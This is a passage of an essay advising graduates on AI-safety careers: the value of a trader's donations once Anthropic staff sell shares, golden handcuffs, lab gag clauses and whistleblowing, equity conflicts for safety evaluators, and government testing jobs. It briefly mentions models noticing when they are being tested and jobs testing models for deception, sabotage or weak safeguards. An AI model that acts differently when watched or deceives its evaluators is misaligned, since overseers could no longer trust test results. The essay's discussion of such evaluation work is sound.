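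The proportional rule may be too pessimistic for a young field. Coefficient's technical safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Under the rule, the last dollar would have lost more than two-thirds of its value, but Julian Hazell, who worked there as a grantmaker, thought the average grant did about as much good per dollar as before. Hazell was judging his own team's work, and the average could hold steady even if the last few grants did less good. Still, new organisations create new uses for money. If the value of a dollar fell only with the square root of total funding, the quant's $200,000 would still be worth $63,000 after a tenfold rise in funding.

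### How much of it might reach AI safety

A tenfold rise would require most of the promises to be kept. The founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Even willing donors' fortunes can grow faster than they give them away. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that by late 2025 Tuna and Moskovitz had given away more than $4 billion but still had about $21 billion because their fortune kept growing.

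Some of the shares will probably go to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts. A donor usually gets the tax relief as soon as she puts money in, and she recommends grants from the account later. She can't take the money back, but it may stay in the account for years.

Much of the money may also go to other causes. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that organisations connected with effective altruism and AI safety are the likely recipients, but effective altruists also care about poverty and animals. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing for a boom in donations. The Public Benefit Fund was set up to increase the benefits of AI, and its first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Only about 60 current and former Anthropic employees have taken effective altruism's best-known pledge, to give at least 10 per cent of their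 income, though far more may share the movement's ideas.

The table applies the proportional rule to three guesses. All three leave out the Public Benefit Fund and start from the same $1.5 billion a year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises counted | Staff and matching, $76bn | Those and the founders', $188bn | Those and the founders', $188bn |
| Share that donors honour | 50% | 60% | 80% |
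| Share for AI safety | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Years over which they spend it | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Extra money a year | $0.8bn | $2.8bn | $15bn |
| What $200,000 is then worth | $133,000 | $69,000 | $18,000 |

The windfall could thus reduce the value of the quant's gift by anything from a third to more than nine-tenths. The middle guess is a reduction of about two-thirds, a serious loss for someone who chose her career mainly for the money. But the promised billions don't necessarily make her donation pointless, because they may not arrive. In 2022, some people left well-paid jobs to work on AI safety because FTX's charitable fund seemed to guarantee plenty of money, but the fund collapsed within months. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* argues that Anthropic's staff earned their shares legitimately, so nobody should need to claw back their gifts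 the way FTX's were clawed back. The shares could still lose most of their value before the staff donate them.

### Money that doesn't come from a lab

A charity that checks Anthropic's safety claims is in an awkward position if its donors' wealth depends on Anthropic. The company's safety policy says that outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company, yet Karnofsky has acknowledged that its employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Those donations can influence a review even if no employee makes a threat, because a charity's director can work out which findings would upset her donors.

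Older money is also partly tied to the labs. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. In November 2025 the stake was estimated to be worth $500 million, and the share price has since risen at least fourfold. They can't profit personally, but the amount they can give still depends partly on the company's success. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations.

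Donations from quants are therefore worth more to an auditor than their size suggests. One donor giving $200,000 a year can't support a team, but 20 such donors could give $4 million a year, enough for about ten researchers if each costs as much as a fellow plus computing. Their money would be most useful if they committed it for several years, so that the team could afford to lose a grant from someone at a lab.

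Independence matters even more to groups that want to stop the labs. According to Transformer, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which both oppose the race to build more powerful AI, are unlikely to receive much money from sales of Anthropic shares. The head of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests, though a grantmaker may turn down a campaign simply because it expects the campaign to fail. Coefficient funds Transformer's publisher.

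For a donor who believes in such work, the relevant total is the funding these groups receive. If the field's funding rises tenfold but theirs only doubles, her $200,000 is still worth $100,000 under the proportional rule. But she needs a reason to trust her own judgement. If ten experienced funders have already rejected a project, they may all have noticed the same fault. A project that nobody has properly examined is a better prospect, and small or obscure projects are more likely to have gone unexamined. Mowshowitz advises people to match their research to the size of the gift, so a donor of $200,000 should probably spend some weeks on it.

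### Political gifts

In 2025 and 2026, American law let one person give a federal candidate at most $3,500 directly for each election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election. Billionaires face the same limit, so the windfall will reduce the value of a quant's $7,000 much less than it reduces the value of an ordinary grant. With her $200,000, she could give the maximum to 28 candidates, provided she is an American citizen or permanent resident.

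Super PACs are political committees that may raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate their spending with a candidate. Direct gifts are more useful to a campaign because it can spend them on its own staff, events and advertising. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found 302 direct gifts from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000 in total. The average was over $12,500 per donor, which implies only about 70 donors. AI-related super PACs had spent $25 million, but Transformer thought the employees' gifts were large enough to help decide some congressional races.

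Private foundations can't pay for election campaigns and face tight limits on lobbying, so much of the money in AI safety can't be used for this work. But more money isn't always better in politics. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that only a handful of groups in Washington can use the coming donations, and that they mostly think alike. If the money flows through them too visibly, it could provoke opponents and make politicians avoid the subject. He says that heavy spending by the industry has already put some candidates off talking about AI. A quant might do more good by supporting a new group that is credible with the party the existing groups can't reach.

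### Giving before the shares unlock

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new diseases, argued for giving early. If a lot of money will reach a charity next year, a dollar is worth more to it this year. Under the proportional rule, if funding rises tenfold, a dollar given before the increase would do as much good as ten given afterwards.

The advantage is smaller in practice, because charities and funders can plan too. An organisation with a year's reserves can spend them now and refill them later, and Berger says Coefficient wants to spend faster because it expects others to give more. An early gift helps most when the charity has no reserves to spend. A new organisation might need $100,000 in January to keep its first employee, and a promise of $1 million in the autumn would come too late.

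This argument favours people who already have money. Someone who starts at a quant firm in January 2027 will have donated little before May unless she receives a signing bonus, and she may not get her first annual bonus until the end of the year. By then, holders of the largest batch of Anthropic's shares will have been free to sell them for months. So the period when a trader's donations are most valuable may be ending just as a new trader starts to earn.

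### A quant and a lab employee as donors

The lab employee's main advantage is donation matching. If she gives $200,000 of Anthropic shares, charities of her choice receive $400,000 with a one-for-one match and $800,000 with a three-for-one match. Anthropic has reserved shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026, so someone with a new offer should get the terms for later recruits in writing. The lock-up will matter less to a new recruit than to existing staff, since it will already have ended if her first shares vest a year after she joins.

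Pledging also gives Anthropic employees a few votes in the company. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic issues special Class E shares to employees, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. The shares carry votes on certain special matters, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. One new employee's pledge is unlikely to decide anything, but a quant gets no vote by donating.

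The quant's advantage is that her cash doesn't depend on one company. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading labs are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude had put the chance at 10 per cent, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI. A crash would therefore shrink both the lab employee's gift and much of the field's other funding, and charities would then need the quant's money most.

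The next table shows what each gift is worth in today's terms, assuming funding rises tenfold if AI companies keep their value and halves if they crash.

| Gift | No crash | Shares fall by 80% | Average with a 10% chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quant: $200,000 in cash | $20,000 | $400,000 | $58,000 |
| Lab: $200,000 in shares, matched 1:1 | $40,000 | $160,000 | $52,000 |
| Lab: $200,000 in shares, matched 3:1 | $80,000 | $320,000 | $104,000 |

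With one-for-one matching, the quant does better if the chance of a crash is more than about 8 per cent. With three-for-one matching, the chance would have to exceed 43 per cent. One of Chen's commenters suggests that funding might be worth much less after a crash, presumably because slower AI progress would make the work less urgent. That would raise the threshold. If a dollar were worth only as much after a crash as it is today, the quant would need a 14 per cent chance of a crash to match the newer lab employee.

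The quant's income isn't entirely safe either, because a firm can cut bonuses if it has more months like Jane Street's July. The lab employee can reduce her risk by giving or selling her shares as soon as the rules allow. She also has to subtract the effect of her work in bringing AGI closer, which may matter more than the difference between the two donations.

### How fast to give when the date is uncertain

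Someone who already has a large sum has to decide how quickly to give it away. Michael Dickens, who had put much of his earnings from a technology start-up into a donor-advised fund, built a simple model for this in May 2026. He assumes that his money won't matter after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition. He isn't sure whether early or late gifts before then do more good, so he would like to give the same amount each year.

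If he knew he had five years, he would give a fifth of the fund every year, and with ten years he would give a tenth. When both are equally likely, he gives half of the fund according to each plan. That comes to 15 per cent of the starting sum in each of the first five years and 5 per cent in each of the next five. With many possible dates, the share of the original fund to give in year *t* is

the sum, over every *T* from *t* onwards, of *P*(*T*) / *T*

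where *P*(*T*) is the probability that exactly *T* years remain at the start. Dickens tried two smooth probability distributions, both with a median of seven years. Both told him to give about 20 per cent at first and less each year after that.

The three AGI dates from the earlier job example give a similar answer. Suppose a donor with $1 million at the start of 2027 sees a 60 per cent chance that AGI arrives at the end of 2029, 30 per cent for 2033 and 10 per cent for 2050. She should give

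0.6/3 + 0.3/7 + 0.1/24 ≈ 24.7 per cent

or $247,000, in each of the first three years. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the original plan tells her to give about $47,000 a year until the end of 2033. Dickens recommends recalculating before each gift, because the passing of time is itself evidence. In 2030 she would put 75 per cent on 2033 and 25 per cent on 2050, which raises the figure slightly, to about $52,000. If AGI does arrive at the end of 2029, she will still have about $259,000 that she never gave.

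The model leaves out investment returns. Dickens normally assumes 5 per cent a year after inflation, which would change the results little. Some readers wanted him to account for the returns of 50 to 100 per cent a year that a few AI funds had earned. He replied that a few years of spectacular gains are no evidence that they will continue, and may even be evidence that they won't.

Two of the model's assumptions matter more. Someone who agrees with L Rudolf L that money will be more powerful after AGI has a reason to keep some of it, if she trusts that she will still own it and can use it. Giving the same amount each year makes sense only if a dollar does about as much good in one year as in another. Dickens expects other people to give more as they grow richer and worry more about AI, and says this strongly affects his own donations. A donor who expects most of Anthropic's promised money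 to reach AI safety should give faster than the formula suggests.

The model is most useful to a lab employee who suddenly has $1 million of shares she can donate. A quant who donates from each year's pay already spreads her donations fairly evenly, and needs the model only for savings or an unusually large bonus.

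## What the job does to judgement and freedom to leave

A quant who plans to give away $200,000 a year has to choose to do it again every year. A lab employee who plans to resign if her company becomes reckless has to recognise when it has, and then give up a job that many of her friends would love. Both plans depend on what the person will want after years in the job, which the job can change.

### How the plan slips

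People who plan to join and then do good usually fail gradually, without ever deciding to give up. Their spending often changes first. Suppose a trader takes home $300,000 a year after tax and hopes to move later to an AI safety charity, where she would take home $80,000. If she spends $80,000 a year, she can move whenever she likes, and each year she waits gives her $220,000 to save or donate. If her spending rises to $200,000, she has only $100,000 left each year, and at the charity she would fall $120,000 short. Her savings from a year of trading would then cover the shortfall for only ten months. She should start to worry when she could no longer live on the charity's salary.

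Unvested shares have a similar effect, and pay designed to make leaving costly is known as golden handcuffs. A recruit with $1.2 million of shares vesting over four years might expect to be free after the fourth, but employers often add new grants as old ones vest. If her employer grants another $400,000 at the end of each year, also vesting over four years, she gives up $1.3 million by leaving after one year and still gives up $1 million by leaving after four. Because a large block is always due the next year, a person in this position keeps postponing her leaving date as it gets close.

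Changes of opinion are harder to notice. A lab employee whose friends all work at the lab hears the company's reasoning every day but rarely hears objections to it. 80,000 Hours advises staff to avoid talking only to people whose income depends on the company's success. If nobody she sees regularly would be glad to hear that she had resigned, she is probably already in that position. A risk that alarmed her when she joined may then stop alarming her. That is fine if she can name the experiment or argument that persuaded her, but otherwise her colleagues' confidence is the more likely cause.

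A researcher's work can also drift from what she was hired to do. Someone hired to test models for deception might spend a month helping with a product launch, then another month, until she is mostly making the product more reliable. Her title stays the same, so to notice the change she has to compare what she did last quarter with the job she accepted.

If someone has a 10 per cent chance each year of dropping her plan, the chance that she still holds to it after four years is about 66 per cent. In the earlier comparison of plans for a lab job starting in 2027, waiting four years for the shares and then founding an organisation was worth 21.8 units to a person who thought AGI was probably far off, while starting safety work at once was worth 14.7. Multiplying the first figure by the chance of keeping to the plan (0.656) lowers it to about 14.3, slightly below the second. The safety researcher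 might give up too, but by then she would already have done several years of the work.

### Bankers, consultants and lawyers who stayed

The best-known recent evidence comes from Simon van Teutem, an Oxford graduate who turned down McKinsey and Morgan Stanley and spent three years writing *The Bermuda Triangle of Talent*, a book about people who had accepted such jobs. According to Roytburg (2026), he interviewed 212 bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, from interns to partners. He says that most had expected to leave after two or three years and that very few did.

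One of them, whom he calls Hunter McCoy, wanted to work in politics or at a think tank. McCoy joined a prestigious law firm to pay off his student loans and planned to leave once he had a certain amount of money. The people around him were always richer, and he raised the amount a little with each bonus and promotion. Then he took on a mortgage and renovated the house. In his mid-forties he was still at the firm, and wanted to stay a few more years so that he could at least buy houses for the children he had hardly seen. He wasn't sure his wife would stay with him if he quit.

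The story convincingly describes how a person gets stuck, but it can't show how often that happens. Roytburg doesn't explain how van Teutem found his interviewees or say how many of them left. Van Teutem was looking for people who had taken the jobs he refused, so he probably heard less from those who spent two years at a bank and then did what they had planned. The interns also can't have told him much about leaving after ten years.

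These people also weren't quants who planned to donate. A quant earns more, so she should be able to reach a savings target much sooner than McCoy could, if she doesn't raise it. But van Teutem found that most of these people were first attracted by status and the feeling of keeping every option open, not by money. A quant firm that rejects nearly all its applicants offers plenty of both.

Nobody seems to have published a retention rate, such as the share of people who entered trading in order to donate and were still donating ten years later. Effective altruism's 10 per cent pledge isn't legally binding, and people who quietly stop giving have little reason to report it. The 10 per cent annual risk used here is therefore only a guess, and the true figure could easily be half or double that.

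### Leaving OpenAI and Anthropic

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused, or who later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars, according to a report by the journalist Kelsey Piper quoted in Willison (2024). OpenAI gave some leavers seven days to sign, although their original terms had allowed 60.

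Sam Altman apologised when the terms became public. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. Leaked documents suggest that he did know, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that allowed OpenAI to take shares back, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Even if OpenAI never did so, the threat could still keep people quiet.

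Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He was risking equity that TIME puts at about $2 million and that he thought was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he didn't yet know what he would say and wasn't sure the sacrifice was worth it. His refusal helped to expose the arrangement, since the people who had signed couldn't mention it. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the ban on criticism, but it kept control of its share sales.

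The shares didn't stop people from leaving. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites Kokotajlo as saying that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI left within several months. People who leave after their shares vest can keep them, so the exit terms probably did more to keep former staff quiet than to retain current staff.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, as he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. A week before resigning he moved into safety research, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, but this didn't relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom". He left on 8 September and accused both companies of gambling with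 people's lives.

His case is a mild test of golden handcuffs. If his grant had been worth $1.2 million over four years, like the hypothetical recruit's, staying two more months would have earned him $150,000. He also still owned OpenAI shares. The same decision would be much harder for someone with five years at Anthropic, a mortgage and most of her savings in the company's stock.

Public resignations are also a biased sample, because people who think they should leave but stay for the money don't publish letters about it. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 and published their reasons, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

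Staying at a lab doesn't prove that the job has distorted someone's judgement either. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. He evidently still had worries and felt free to voice them. An outsider can't tell whether he stays because he can do the most good there or partly because leaving is hard, and he may find it hard to tell too.

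### What the labs let staff say now

OpenAI's written rules have improved a good deal. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation, and the company runs an anonymous reporting line. The previous version, OpenAI (2024), said staff could make lawful disclosures to outside bodies. In January 2026 AIWI, a campaign group for AI whistleblowers, judged the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). Current and former employees still may not disclose trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure.

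That exception mattered in October's dispute over the safety staff OpenAI had dismissed. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the company accused three researchers of breaking its rules on sensitive information by giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, doubts this explanation because the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings but first gave each a different and rather weak reason. OpenAI hasn't published what they shared, so nobody outside can judge whether the policy should have covered them, and a cautious employee will probably assume that it wouldn't cover her.

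Until this autumn, Google DeepMind's contracts for new recruits in Britain included a lifetime ban on criticising the company. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned over Google's military work, drew attention to the clause in October, and her former colleagues then found it in their own contracts. Google has since limited the ban for new recruits to the time they work there, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. An executive told existing staff that the company wouldn't enforce the ban against people who leave, but it remains in their contracts.

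British law voids any such term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. The disclosure must be in the public interest and tend to show something like a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A researcher who reveals that her lab hid a dangerous test result might qualify, but one who objects only that the lab is moving too fast might not, and she would have to pay a lawyer to find out. An employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* thought an unenforceable clause could only be there to intimidate people.

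Anthropic promised in its 2024 safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. It has since rewritten the policy, so a recruit should check that her own contract includes this commitment. As of November 2025, neither Anthropic nor xAI had published its internal whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

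Applicants can sometimes negotiate better terms before they join. Joe Carlsmith, for example, agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He can publish anything else, including on AI, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed. A graduate can ask for the same terms but may not get them, because Carlsmith is well known and had an alternative.

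### Whether safety staff should own shares

When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, one reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity. The reader argued that a person who judges whether an AI is safe should at least make sure she won't lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't.

Suppose a safety evaluator owns $2 million of shares in her lab and thinks a model needs three more months of testing. If the delay would lower the share price by 10 per cent, following her advice would cost her $200,000. She is unlikely to suppress a clear danger for that. But the evidence is seldom clear, and she may be a little more willing to believe that an alarming result was a fluke.

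An Anthropic employee replied that he had never noticed money influencing him when he argued for things that would cost the company. He thought his friends, his status and the pleasure of being an insider biased him far more. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice most of their biases, so this was weak evidence that money hadn't influenced him. Both may be right. If the social influences are larger, refusing shares removes only the smaller bias, though that one is easier to remove.

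The employee had legally committed half his shares to charity, but this changes the conflict of interest more than it removes it. If the evaluator pledges $1 million of her shares and Anthropic adds three for each one, her charities stand to receive $4 million. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would then cost her $100,000 and the charities $400,000. If she cares about those charities as much as she should, she has more reason than before to want a high share price.

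Some people defend equity because a warning is more credible when it costs the speaker money, but this depends on who is listening. Inside a company, an employee can tell her colleagues that she will lose as much as they will from a delay and still wants it. Outsiders often suspect that labs talk about danger to make their products sound impressive, and an employee with shares can't easily prove otherwise. Coxon, by contrast, could point out that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

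Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now and keep the question open. He cited the good he could do by donating, security, the freedom to pay for his own projects, and perhaps having children, and he acknowledged that some of these reasons were for himself. He also worried that if a norm against equity meant large pay cuts for safety staff alone, researchers who cared about both safety and money would drift towards capabilities jobs.

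A lab could avoid that by paying safety staff the same total in cash. This seems best for staff whose verdicts outsiders need to trust. Auditors already work under a similar rule, which bars them from owning shares in the companies they audit. Being paid in cash matters less for a junior engineer who has no say in any release. But she may want to be an auditor or a regulator later, and 80,000 Hours warns that employers who value independence may be wary of someone who still owns part of a lab.

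### When the job improves judgement

People who change their minds while working at a lab can have good reasons. Before Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, he expected AGI around 2050. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that by June 2024 he gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. That now looks somewhat early even to him, but 2050 looks further from the mark. It is unclear how much the job changed his forecast, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in those years and many outsiders changed their forecasts too.

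Coxon learned things at work that an outsider might have dismissed as speculation. For example, he told Mills that models noticing when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact" of the job. People who stay outside to protect their judgement can end up with confident opinions about models they have never used. An independent critic also risks losing friends, donors and her reputation if she changes her position.

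A change of view deserves more trust when it makes the job look worse, because pay and promotion don't reward it. But growing more alarmed about AI can still serve a lab's interests. Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. Someone who becomes more frightened of AI and concludes that her own company must therefore go faster should examine that reasoning carefully.

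High pay can also buy independence. The trader who spends $80,000 a year and saves $220,000 can live for two years and nine months on each year's savings, but only if she can access the money. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that he was stressed about having a "huge proportion" of his net worth in vested shares he couldn't yet sell. Much of his wealth therefore still depended on how OpenAI did after he left.

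### Safeguards and the evidence for them

80,000 Hours recommends that people who join a lab keep close friends outside it, pay attention to what the work is doing, and stay financially and psychologically ready to quit. This advice is sensible, but 80,000 Hours offers no evidence that following it helps people keep their judgement. Kokotajlo and Coxon managed to leave, but nobody has counted the people who took the same precautions and stayed too long.

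For spending, there is at least evidence from ordinary workers. The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi asked employees to commit part of their future pay rises to a pension. Those who joined the scheme raised their saving from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of pay over 40 months, and most stayed in it through four rises although they could leave at any time. But they had chosen to join, so some might have saved more anyway. A trader could do the same by arranging in her first month for most of each later rise to go straight to a charitable fund.

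Giving every year also protects a donor against a change of heart. Suppose she can spare $200,000 a year for ten years and has a 10 per cent chance each year of permanently losing interest in giving. If she donates at the end of each year, she can expect to give about $1.17 million. If she saves the money to donate at the end of the ten years, she can expect to give about $700,000, before investment gains.

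To protect her views, she can write down what she believes about the risks and what would make her resign before she starts, and give a copy to a friend outside the company who will bring it up. Carlsmith had published his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic, and said he would treat being unable to write freely as a strong reason to leave. A written record makes it hard to forget that she once thought differently, though it can't stop her from rationalising the change.

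Van Teutem thinks arrangements that make leaving less risky do more to help people escape golden handcuffs than moral resolve does. Someone joining a lab could live on her salary as if the shares were worthless, keep a year's expenses in cash, and talk to another possible employer every year. Before accepting the offer, she should also ask to see every document the company would want her to sign when she leaves.

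## Comparing the alternatives and making the decision

Even a recruit who has read every document needs other jobs to compare the offer with. Labs and quant firms recruit so hard that many candidates never look further. 80,000 Hours counts hundreds of jobs, most of them non-technical, at organisations working on the risks of AI, a field with only a few thousand full-time staff.

### Government testing bodies

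Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and tells the labs and ministers what it finds. Its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed on 30 September 2026, was for people to attack the safeguards on such models. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of base salary. Base salary is about half of the top figure, so the contribution at that level is worth about £21,600 a year. In 2025, OpenAI's British staff earned on average more than five times the institute's top pay, excluding shares.

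The AI Security Institute has few openings at any one time. 80,000 Hours' *UK Government, AI Security Institute* listing has six, while the institute's own *Careers* page shows only one, for a workplace technology engineer. Technical applicants go through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. The institute can hire them from almost any country, but some posts need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain. It prefers but doesn't require candidates to have published at leading machine-learning conferences.

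In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Narayan (2026) says the institute's tests have found many vulnerabilities that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. He doesn't say how serious the vulnerabilities were or whether the labs would have found them anyway, and he has an interest in making the institute look useful. Still, few outsiders can get a lab to change a model before release.

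The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), offered $120,579 to $195,200 for a post that took applications for less than four weeks in December 2025, according to its parent agency, NIST (2025). NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researcher arrangements, which may suit someone who wants to try the work first. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, enough to pay about 77 people at the top of the advertised range with nothing left for computing. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* criticises slow federal hiring and notes that no statute authorises CAISI, which presumably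 makes it easier for an administration to weaken.

According to NIST, CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. But in June 2026, Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026). Unpublished findings can still reach officials and labs, but they don't put public pressure on anyone to act. An applicant therefore has reason to ask who will see her results and who can block their release.

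### Nonprofits, politics and journalism

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work outside government. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is a good example of what they can achieve, even though the company controlled what METR could publish. Salaries vary a lot, but technical nonprofits compete for people who could earn the equivalent of about $200,000 a year as Anthropic fellows. 80,000 Hours also suggests university groups, and companies that build AI products in fields such as medicine without advancing the frontier. Engineers at these companies can still learn machine learning.

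Policy jobs include posts at think tanks, such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and in legislators' offices. The clearest recent success for people in these jobs came in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Many groups had campaigned against the moratorium, including some concerned with child safety or states' rights rather than AGI, so no one adviser can claim much of the credit. Pay is a serious obstacle, since a junior aide in Congress may earn little more than the $45,000 minimum that the House of Representatives set for its staff in 2022.

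Journalism can achieve a lot with very few people. Kelsey Piper's reports on OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, made the company back down within weeks. She needed leaked documents and former employees willing to take risks, so her success is also evidence that people who have worked inside a lab are useful. Staff jobs in journalism are scarce and usually pay far less than engineering, but almost anyone can write a newsletter in the evenings for three months and see whether officials or researchers read it.

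### The call to do something ambitious

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L urges readers to be ambitious, which is more urgent in some careers than in others. He expects that human achievement in the hard sciences will probably end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. Starting a company is easier than before because AI lets a small team do more, but investors may later run hundreds of AI-staffed start-ups without human founders. Politics may stay open to people longest, because voters will probably want human representatives. If he is right, a would-be founder has more reason to hurry than a would-be politician.

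He is less helpful about what to do, and admits that he doesn't know how to keep society open to change.

L Rudolf L's own career is a fair test of the advice. He is Rudolf Laine, who suspended a machine-learning PhD at Oxford and became chief technology officer of Workshop Labs, according to Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse*. He and Luke Drago wanted to keep people economically useful by helping them teach their skills to private AIs that those people would control. Workshop Labs joined Thinking Machines, itself an AI lab, in April 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Thinking Machines acquires Workshop Labs* (2026), and both men now work there. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) reports that in March Thinking Machines agreed to deploy Nvidia chips drawing at least a gigawatt, about as much power as 750,000 homes use.

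In his essay, he regretted that people who could have done something ambitious joined a lab for safe money instead. He tried the ambitious thing first, so it would be unfair to call his move hypocrisy, but he was working at a lab less than a year and a half after publishing the essay. Drago and Laine say the mission continues at their new employer. Founding a company and joining a lab can evidently be stages of one career, and a founder may arrive with more standing than an ordinary recruit. There isn't enough public evidence to say whether Workshop Labs changed anyone's economic prospects.

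In the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago recommends taking career risks, but we mostly hear this advice from people whose own risks turned out fairly well. Suppose 100 people leave their jobs to start AI safety projects. Ninety achieve nothing, nine achieve one unit of good each, and one achieves 50. The average is 0.59 units, which may beat a safe job, but the typical founder achieves nothing. Without the one great success, the average falls to 0.09. The case for trying therefore depends almost entirely on a rare result whose size and probability nobody can estimate well.

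The available success rates don't settle which option is best. In America, about a fifth of new businesses close within a year and about half within five years, but a business can survive for decades without influencing anything. Fellowships look much safer. MATS has reported that roughly four-fifths of its alumni went on to work in AI safety, and many of the first Anthropic fellows found safety jobs at the company. But both programmes reject most applicants, and those they accept might have found such work anyway. Getting a job in the field is also a much lower standard of success than completing a project that changes something.

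Failure can also do harm. A clumsy campaign can make legislators wary of the next one, and a weak testing company can declare dangerous models safe.

People also differ in how easily they could recover from failure. Laine suspended his PhD, which normally lets a student return, and he had a Cambridge degree and a published set of tests that OpenAI had used before releasing models. 80,000 Hours tells undecided people that five years in AI probably won't set them back, since they can usually return to their old path. That is reasonable advice for a software engineer with savings, but much worse for someone who supports her parents or whose visa depends on her employer. She can still do something ambitious, but she needs a grant or a salary before she resigns, and waiting for one doesn't mean she lacks courage.

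### Five steps to a decision

1. Name the route to influence in one sentence, including who will act differently. "I'll help AI go well" is too vague. "I'll test models for sabotage and report to the person who can delay a release" is specific enough to investigate, because she can ask whether that person really has the power. Someone who chooses the money route should name the kind of project she will fund and why it lacks money.

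2. Write down the best real alternative. It has to be an offer in hand or something she could probably get within a few months, which rules out the perfect job she has never applied for. 80,000 Hours advises people with some work experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people in the field, and then to apply to several organisations. A candidate with one offer should therefore ask for more time and use it to get a second.

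3. Estimate the marginal contribution of each option, including any harm from bringing AGI closer and her donations at the value they will have when she gives them. The person who hires for the post can often say how good the runner-up was. Fit matters here too. 80,000 Hours guesses that people can achieve at least ten times as much in a path that really suits them, but gives no data for this, so it is safer to rely on evidence such as how well she did in a trial project.

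4. Set a date by which the plan must have produced something. If she gives real weight to AGI by the early 2030s, a plan with nothing to show by the end of 2028 is probably too slow. For an unfamiliar job, 80,000 Hours suggests a trial of 3 to 12 months followed by a review. She also needs a backup plan that would leave her reasonably well placed if AGI took decades.

5. Write the conditions for leaving before signing, while she has no colleagues to disappoint.

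### A graduate with a quant offer and a lab offer

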